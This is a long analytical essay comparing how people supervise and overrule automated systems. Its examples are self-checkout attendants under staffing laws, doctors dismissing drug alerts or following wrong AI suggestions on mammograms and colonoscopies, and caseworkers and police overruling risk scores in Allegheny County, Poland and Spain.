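The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1446* (2024) quotes a much stronger claim from the bill's author, that self-checkout causes 16 times as much "shrink" (missing stock) as cashiers do. This is not the committee's own finding. It does not contradict the survey. If self-checkout handled 29 per cent of sales and lost 16 times as much on each, it would account for 87 per cent of losses at checkouts. If about a quarter of missing stock disappeared at checkouts, that would be 20 to 25 per cent of all losses. This calculation shows only that both figures could be true.

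### When self-checkout saves labour

Let *m* be the number of machines per attendant, and let *k* be how many times as long a shopper takes to check out as a cashier would. If the machines are always in use, the store pays for *k*/*m* as much staff time per sale as at a staffed till. With an invented but plausible *k* of 2, this gives:

| Machines per attendant | Paid time per sale, machines always in use | Paid time per sale, machines in use half the time |
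|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 133% |
| 2 | 100% | 200% |

The percentages compare the attendant's time with that of a cashier who is never idle. They leave out stolen goods and the price of the machines. They also include the attendant's idle time as wasted, which is wrong if the attendant can use it to stock shelves.

The claim that self-checkout saves labour therefore holds best where one person covers many busy machines, or can do other work while few people are checking out. A cashier at a petrol-station shop told Moradi and colleagues that the machines freed her to make drinks and restock. The manager of a convenience store on a military base had asked for a third employee and got a self-checkout machine instead, which his boss jokingly called "your third employee".

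Self-checkout reduces the store's paid labour, but it can increase the total time that staff and shoppers spend on a sale. At a staffed till, a one-minute sale takes a minute each from the cashier and the shopper, or two minutes in total. With eight machines per attendant and a *k* of 2, the shopper spends two minutes and the attendant a quarter of a minute. The total rises to two and a quarter minutes, even though the store's wage cost falls by three quarters. Shoppers may still save time if they avoid a long queue.

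Theft can also cancel out the savings from self-checkout. Target, Walmart and Dollar General have all cut back on it, often citing losses.

### Long Beach's ordinance

In August 2025, Long Beach became the first American city to limit by law how many self-checkout machines one employee can supervise. Supporters originally proposed one employee for every two machines, which would have eliminated the saving, based on the figures above. The council settled on one for every three.

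The ordinance took effect on 21 September 2025, according to the employment-law blog Cal Peculiarities (2025). It covers drugstores and large food shops, mainly those over 15,000 square feet. These stores must assign at least one employee to self-checkout whenever it is open, and that person may have no duties that interfere with watching it. According to the law firm Littler, managers and supervisors do not count towards the ratio, and a staffed till must be open too. Shoppers may bring at most 15 items to the machines, and no goods from locked cases.

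The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000, according to California Employment Law Report (2025). The city left enforcement to private lawsuits. Modica, the city manager, had warned that city enforcement could require three to five more staff and cost $500,000 to $1 million.

Within days, the Long Beach Post reported, all four Vons supermarkets in the city had closed their self-checkout lanes and put up signs blaming the ordinance. In August 2026 the city published a memo based on a survey of 13 store managers and company representatives. Ten of the 13 stores had closed self-checkout and the other three had restricted it, according to the newspaper.

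The closures make economic sense. With a *k* of 2, eight machines do the work of four cashiers. Under the ordinance they need three attendants, so the store saves one worker at most, and only when the machines are busy. That saving may not cover the extra theft. Stores also used the closures to put pressure on the council, which they blamed in signs to shoppers.

Retailers reported longer queues and complained about the 15-item limit, because individually counted produce and bottle deposits can push a small purchase over it. Some said they were considering the rules when deciding whether to open more stores in the city. Unions said the law had lightened their members' workload, improved service and made stores safer. Several operators confirmed they now had more staff around the checkouts.

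Nobody yet knows whether the ordinance reduced theft. Before it passed, Modica reported that the city had no data separating theft at self-checkout from other shoplifting. Recorded shoplifting was already falling, from 819 cases in the early months of 2024 to 753 in the same period of 2025. Without a baseline for self-checkout theft, a further fall would be weak evidence that the ordinance worked.

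### The argument over fixed ratios

Costa Mesa councilman Mike Buley called the city's self-checkout law "a solution in search of a problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Costa Mesa passes law regulating self-checkout lanes* (2026). He argued that stores already have good reason to prevent theft and that the union can negotiate workloads. He has a point about theft. A store that loses more to thieves than an extra attendant would cost can hire one, and the big chains' retreat from self-checkout suggests that they respond to losses. But some of the harm from understaffing falls on attendants, who put up with abuse, and on shoppers, who have to wait, so the number of staff that maximises profit may still be too low.

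Fox LA's *Santa Ana votes to restrict fully automated self-checkouts* reports that the California Retailers Association says such rules raise prices and described Santa Ana's ordinance as a ban on self-checkout. The ordinance does not ban self-checkout, but most of the surveyed Long Beach stores switched their machines off in response to a similar staffing ratio. A union that wants more staffed tills may count that as a success, but the ratio has had little chance to improve how the machines are supervised.

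A limit on waiting times, or a ban on giving attendants a second job while they supervise, would address the workload more directly than a required ratio of employees to machines. Stores could then run more machines per person if they reduced false alerts. Lawmakers prefer ratios partly because inspectors can count employees and machines much more easily than they can measure waits.

### Other cities and states

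Rosenquist and Stilley's *From Long Beach to Providence* reports that Costa Mesa and Santa Ana adopted nearly identical ordinances that took effect in April and June 2026. It also lists bills pending in Massachusetts, Ohio and New York City, and others that died in Connecticut and Washington when the legislatures adjourned.

California's legislature has not passed a statewide rule. A 2024 bill requiring one employee for every two machines failed in the Assembly. Its successor, SB 442, dropped the ratio and required a staffed till whenever self-checkout is open. It passed the state Senate in June 2025 but stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB442* (2025). The 2026 session has closed, so the bill has probably died.

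On 18 June 2026, Rhode Island enacted the first state law on self-checkout, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026) requires grocery stores to keep one staffed till open for every three self-checkout machines in use, except before 8 a.m., after 8 p.m. and in emergencies. San Francisco is considering a similar rule, according to Hughes's *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts to number of human cashier* (2026).

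Rhode Island's ratio guarantees shoppers a cashier, but it doesn't limit how many machines one attendant watches. A store with four open tills may run twelve machines and have one employee watch them all. The act does relieve employees of all other duties while they monitor self-checkout, which would have helped the Vons worker, who also had to handle a telephone and locked cases.

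## Clinicians who can overrule diagnostic and prescribing software

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs on a computer, and the software compares each order with the patient's record. If the patient is allergic to the drug, or already takes something that interacts with it, an alert appears. The doctor who placed the order decides whether the alert is justified, whereas at a self-checkout an attendant handles the alerts a shopper triggers. Medical researchers call it an override when the doctor goes ahead despite the alert.

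### Alerts that doctors can dismiss

*Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops from hard stops. A soft stop offers information, and the doctor usually only has to acknowledge it to continue. A hard stop blocks the order, or allows it only after a substantial step such as calling a pharmacist.

Doctors dismiss most soft stops, which are alerts they can override. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an earlier estimate that clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. They do so partly because there are so many. At two Saudi hospitals, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Doctors there overrode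 95 per cent of all alerts, and often gave no reason.

The right override rate depends on how many alerts deserve attention, so a high rate is not necessarily careless. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that hundreds of American hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), is an extreme case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays in which only 12 per cent of the program's alerts were correct. A doctor who acted on every correct alert and dismissed every false one would have overridden 88 per cent of them. The program also missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had not recognised how badly it performed because each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time.

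A better test of carelessness is to review patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug-interaction alerts in American primary care. Doctors overrode about 60 per cent of the alerts. Reviewers judged 68.2 per cent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

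*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2 per cent of alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged only 29.4 per cent of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. If the samples were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 19 per cent of the interaction alerts (0.60 × 0.318) and 55 per cent of the kidney alerts (0.782 × 0.706). The kidney alerts were wrongly dismissed almost three times as often, although their override rate was less than a third higher.

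An override doesn't always mean that the doctor disagrees with the alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 per cent of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reason, given in 33 per cent of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27 per cent, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they meant what they said, about 60 per cent of the overrides followed the alert's advice, but they may have picked whichever reason got them past the screen fastest.

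### Alerts that block the order

If doctors click past alerts, a hospital can make that harder to do. A team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania tried this in 2006 and 2007, in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. One group met a nearly hard stop when they ordered both drugs, and the other followed standard practice.

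According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians who faced the block went at least ten minutes without ordering the drug after 57.2 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the other group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because of delays in giving four patients a drug they needed. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm, but Strom said in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* that the block "actually hurt people".

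The group with the block received 194 of the trial's 342 alerts. Its members dropped 111 orders, compared with about 26 expected at the other group's rate. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders and delayed treatment for four patients, or roughly one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled seriously, which a count of orders dropped within ten minutes doesn't measure.

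In a hard stop's fallback state, the patient goes without whatever the doctor ordered. A patient can usually manage without a repeat of the same blood test. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system where doctors who wanted to repeat any of more than 1,200 laboratory tests had to telephone the laboratory. They did so after 3 per cent of alerts, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the telephone. For an urgent drug, the hospital needs a way to override the block within a minute or two, with somebody always there to answer.

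### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Automation bias is more of a danger with software that suggests a diagnosis than with drug alerts, because the software gives its answer before the doctor has settled on one, while a drug alert appears after the doctor has made a decision.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

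| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the software's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was, which can lead to needless further tests for the patient.

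No AI system produced the suggestions. The researchers chose which ones would be wrong, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from software, not how good any real system is. The share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the damage from bad advice.

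With those limits in mind, the figures can go into the calculation used earlier for reviewers in general. If the rates in the table hold for the 40 test mammograms, the very experienced radiologists rated about 71 per cent of them correctly and the inexperienced about 62 per cent. Somebody who simply copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent. So only the most experienced group did any better than the bad advice they were meant to check, and only barely. (A rating one step off counts as wrong here, even where the patient would have received the same care.)

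Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In July 2026, a group led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham published an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers and 60 mammograms. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that 14 of the mammograms showed cancers the AI had missed. The readers detected a median of 71 per cent of these cancers without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Pesapane explains in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that eye-tracking showed the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not flagged a concern.

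Accurate prompts, by contrast, direct readers' attention to lesions. In a 2025 experiment reported by RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women. With AI support, they were more accurate and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. The net effect on patients therefore depends on how many cancers the program misses. If it misses one cancer in ten and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 points, it has to raise sensitivity on the rest by about 3.6 points (0.1 × 32 / 0.9) to offset the loss.

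Dratsch proposed showing users how likely each suggestion is to be right, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA. The evidence on training is not encouraging so far. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Despite the training, those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because all the physicians were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

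In another experiment in the same review, physicians did about equally badly when given the same wrong advice, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that the problem is not limited to advice from machines.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor watches. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who use this software perform without it. The study is probably the most cited evidence of skill loss from medical AI.

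*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) details a study of records from four Polish centres that introduced diagnostic software in late 2021 and then did some colonoscopies with it and others without. The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

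The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after the software arrived, so something else may have changed. The share of women among the patients fell from 62 to 55 per cent, but this should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas. Selection is a more serious worry. Zhou points out that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients were examined without the software after it arrived. If doctors used the AI more often for patients likely to have adenomas, the unassisted detection rate would fall even if nobody's skill had changed. The study also lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and hurried inspections find fewer adenomas.

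The loss did not show up in the most dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but they give no evidence of one.

In the journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, and they want doctors to practise regularly with the AI switched off, much like Bainbridge's manual period in every shift. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, and compared the possible deskilling with pilots' loss of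 manual skill.

They also raised the possibility that the trials favouring the software overstate its benefit. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with the software and 36.7 per cent without it. If the doctors in the unassisted groups had already lost some skill through using AI, that loss would account for part of the eight-point difference. In the worst case, if they had lost the full six points seen in Poland in every trial, the software would have added only two points to what doctors found before it existed.

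Later studies make the worst case look unlikely. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent with the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, there was no real change between their first and last rates.

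For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a loss that large seems improbable in Norway, although a smaller one is possible. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything.

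A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance on unassisted colonoscopies, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But it covered a single centre, and the software's developers were among the researchers, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over three years. Together, the studies make lasting skill loss among experienced doctors look less likely than it did in 2025. They provide much less evidence about people who learn the job with the software always on.

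### The Swedish screening trial

All these doctors, with or without AI, had to examine every patient in much the same way. The MASAI trial in Sweden instead used software to decide how much human attention each scan should get.

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, a program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas, but it never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her scan.

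The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

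| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44 per cent fewer readings to do than with double reading, or about 1.12 readings per scan instead of two. If every scan had one reading, only about 12 per cent had a second, ignoring extra readings to settle disagreements.

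The interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so they can conclude that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

This is reassuring because the design seemed weakest where a single radiologist reads the low-scoring scans. That radiologist sees very few cancers and may relax because the scores are low. The Nottingham experiment suggests that they might then miss most of the cancers the program has missed. In Norwegian screening data, the version of the program used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of those that turned up between rounds. If single readers had missed many more cancers, interval cancers should have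 risen in the AI group, but they didn't.

In MASAI, radiologists read the scans themselves, with marks to help them, rather than accepting or rejecting a finished diagnosis. The time saved on low-risk scans went to a second opinion where cancer was most likely. This differs from asking one doctor to approve every AI output, and the difference probably matters a lot. Drug alerts do nearly the opposite of MASAI, because they interrupt doctors so often over trivial risks that doctors click through the serious warnings just as quickly. The MASAI trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks, since the AI group had both.

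Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, guarded against automation bias more directly. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than ordinary double reading. The drawback is cost, because both radiologists still have to read every scan.

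The benefit of detecting the extra cancers in MASAI is also uncertain. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interpreted them as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That may be right, but screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would have been diagnosed later, when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused problems. None of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

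### When a doctor and a program do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

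Under this demanding benchmark, a doctor who improves from 70 to 80 per cent with the help of a program that scores 90 counts as a loss, even though the doctor's patients are better off. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people seldom reach what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, where they correct the program's errors and leave its right answers alone.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and some without. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this.

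MASAI shows that a combination of radiologist and software can be clearly better than the existing service of two radiologists, which is the comparison a hospital usually wants. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because the trial had no group in which the software decided alone, so nobody knows whether the combination would have beaten it.

Sánchez offers a plausible explanation for why AI has helped more with images than with written cases. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but a doctor checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning to tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one. This remains a hypothesis, and it rests heavily on one small trial with an old model. If newer models have widened the gap between the program and the doctor, larger losses from combining them would be expected based on the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, unless doctors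 also learn when to defer.

Sánchez explains that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from the software may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

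## Caseworkers who can overrule a risk score

Public agencies give risk scores to caseworkers, job-centre clerks and police officers, and count on them to notice when a score is wrong. But a caseworker who overrules a score may never learn whether that was right, because the score is a forecast and the caseworker's decision can change the outcome. If a social worker visits a family and the child stays safe, the visit may have helped, or the child may never have been in danger. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert, by contrast, will often learn within days whether the drug harmed the patient.

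Researchers know most about how this works in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county has published a lot about its scoring tool, including a fault that showed staff the wrong scores for over a year.

### What the screener sees

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call screener decides whether to *screen in* the report, which sends a social worker to investigate, or to *screen it out*. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate the most serious allegations, such as sexual abuse, and lets them decide whether to investigate the rest. These discretionary reports made up 79 per cent of all reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

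Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records such as earlier reports, jail stays, juvenile probation and births. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the child at highest risk. The score estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes this as the likelihood of "harm", which is a little misleading because harm can go unnoticed and removal depends on decisions by caseworkers and courts.

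Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* how they built the current type of model. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that prediction partly because custody disputes can produce many calls about the same child, and partly because it overrepresented Black children.

For most reports, the screener sees the score on a bar running from green to red and can decide freely. For very high and very low scores, the software hides the number and preselects a decision. A score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household, triggers a "high-risk protocol" that sets the default to screen in (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A score of 1 to 12, with no child under seven, sets the default to screen out. Supervisors can override either default, and in the 2019 version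 they had to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk report. About a quarter of reports met the high-risk criteria that year.

The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so a wrong one can't bias the investigation directly.

In the developers' test data, 48 per cent of high-risk reports were followed within two years by a court removing a child from the family. A supervisor could therefore turn down many of these reports and be right that no removal would follow, although a family may need a visit even if a court never removes a child.

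Because removal is the child welfare system's own decision, the developers also compared the scores with hospital records. Children in high-risk reports had 1.46 times the odds of being treated for an abusive injury. As a control, they used cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, and found no strong link overall. Among children who weren't Black, however, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. The hospital comparison therefore supports the score less strongly than the developers suggest.

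### What happened when the scores were wrong

During the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. The county later found and disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with corrected data and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were more than 12 points too low.

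At that time, a high enough removal score gave the report a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a screener could still screen out the report with a supervisor's approval.

| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Would have qualified for the label, before the tool | 58% |
| Qualified for the label by the corrected score, after the tool | 71% |
| Displayed the label | 66% |
| Displayed the label by mistake | 57% |
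| Displayed a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |

In the last two rows, screeners investigated reports with underestimated scores about twice as often. The rows would be the same if screeners had simply followed the display. Their decisions also matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reason. When a score of 11 to 15 was too low, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited, compared with 15 per cent for the other reports in that range.

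Screeners were worse at disregarding scores that were too high. They and their supervisors rejected 43 per cent of the mistaken labels, compared with 34 per cent of all labels. Overestimates below the highest scores had little visible effect on their decisions.

The screeners could resist the wrong scores because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's actual history in the county records that the faulty queries had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, and Bainbridge had the same worry about the successors of the first plant operators. The researchers also suggest that the tool's lack of explanations may have helped. A list of factors might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records.

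This does not prove that screeners detected errors, because the corrected scores used records as they stood later, and some details, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, can change as a case develops. If investigations added information that raised the corrected scores, some original scores would look too low because staff had investigated those reports. The researchers think such changes mattered much less than the false zeros, and they are probably right.

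The other reason is that screeners may have given the score little weight. Among reports that deserved the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score the display showed. That makes it hard to explain why the rate for such reports rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the tool arrived. Perhaps the tool made staff pay more attention to family history in general, even when the score was wrong. A screener who forms their own view and relies little on the score is well protected against its errors, but also benefits less when it is right.

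Later research suggests that screeners use scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match the score.

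### Did discretion change racial disparities?

Critics of the tool feared that it would send investigators to Black families more often, because it learns from records of a system that already investigated them more. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of screeners' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone. The gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children was 9 per cent with the screeners and would have been 20 per cent with the tool alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the study as showing that workers reduced the tool's bias by overriding its mistakes.

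The county's review cites research more favourable to the tool. Rittenhouse and co-authors found in 2023 that introducing the tool cut the racial gap in screen-in rates for the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In a separate evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated that the overall gap fell by 32 per cent. The county has an interest in these results, and two of the three researchers on the Rittenhouse study helped develop the tool.

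Cheng compared screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, while Rittenhouse compared screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't. Their findings can both be right if screeners treat families more equally than the tool would, and more equally with the tool than they did before they had it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked only at the first 17 months, found slightly lower screen-in rates for Black children and slightly higher ones for white children, but no significant change in disparities.

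Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills found that the racial gap in investigations halved. *Better Together?* (2025), a later version of their paper, finds that access to the tool reduced unwarranted investigations of Black children with low scores. The gap in hospital treatment for injuries also narrowed, by 56 per cent according to the county's review. The injury result matters because an agency can shrink the gap in investigations by investigating more white families needlessly, which wouldn't reduce injuries to Black children.

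Allegheny County still describes the tool as in use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme for predictive tools in child welfare, so more screeners may soon have to decide when to overrule such a tool.

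### Polish clerks and Spanish police officers

In Allegheny County, staff rejected about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations. Polish job-centre clerks rejected almost none.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer and entered the answers, and GISWatch reports that each entry earned between 0 and 8 points. The clerk had to choose each answer from a fixed list, even though the questions sounded open. According to HIIG, a German research institute, the question about what mainly kept the person from returning to work had 22 permitted answers. The software put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third, which offered the least help.

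The clerk could then accept or change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results. They changed so few mainly because they lacked time to consider the decision in detail, but also because they feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned it. The labour ministry called the profile advisory but also wanted offices to decide more uniformly. By accepting the result, a clerk followed the ministry's own system and avoided having a personal decision to defend.

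Unemployed people had no right to appeal the result either, and profiling shut many of them out of employment programmes, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that collected statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed staff and clients, recommended introducing appeals. Without them, the ministry also lacked a source of evidence on how often the profiles were wrong.

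Spain's VioGén system, launched in 2007, helps police judge how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that determines what protection the woman receives. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater.

Police who use Viogén seldom change its risk scores. In 2024, officials told the New York Times that police accept the scores about 95 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The same figure appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021 without access to the system's internal data. reframe[Tech] attributes the figure to a 2014 study, so it may describe how police worked a decade ago, and its repetition is weak evidence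 that it still holds.

Lobna Hemid was one of the women whose score the police accepted. An officer in Madrid answered 35 yes-or-no questions about her in 2022, and VioGén rated her risk as low. According to the New York Times account quoted in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024), she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

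A terrible outcome after a low score doesn't by itself prove the score was wrong. According to The Star, about 14 per cent of women with a low score have reported further harm, and perhaps that is the level of risk "low" stands for. The New York Times found, in a judicial review of 98 killings by partners or former partners, that 55 of the women had scored low or negligible. Interpreting that number requires knowing what share of all assessed women received those scores. If it was 80 per cent (an invented figure), women with higher scores would have been about three times as likely to be killed as the rest, so the software would have ranked the risks fairly well.

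Still, officers can achieve little by changing so few scores. Suppose they raise 5 in every 100 low scores and pick only from the 14 women whom a partner would otherwise harm again. The other 9 would keep their original scores. In practice officers would reach fewer than 5 of the 14, because some of their choices would be wrong.

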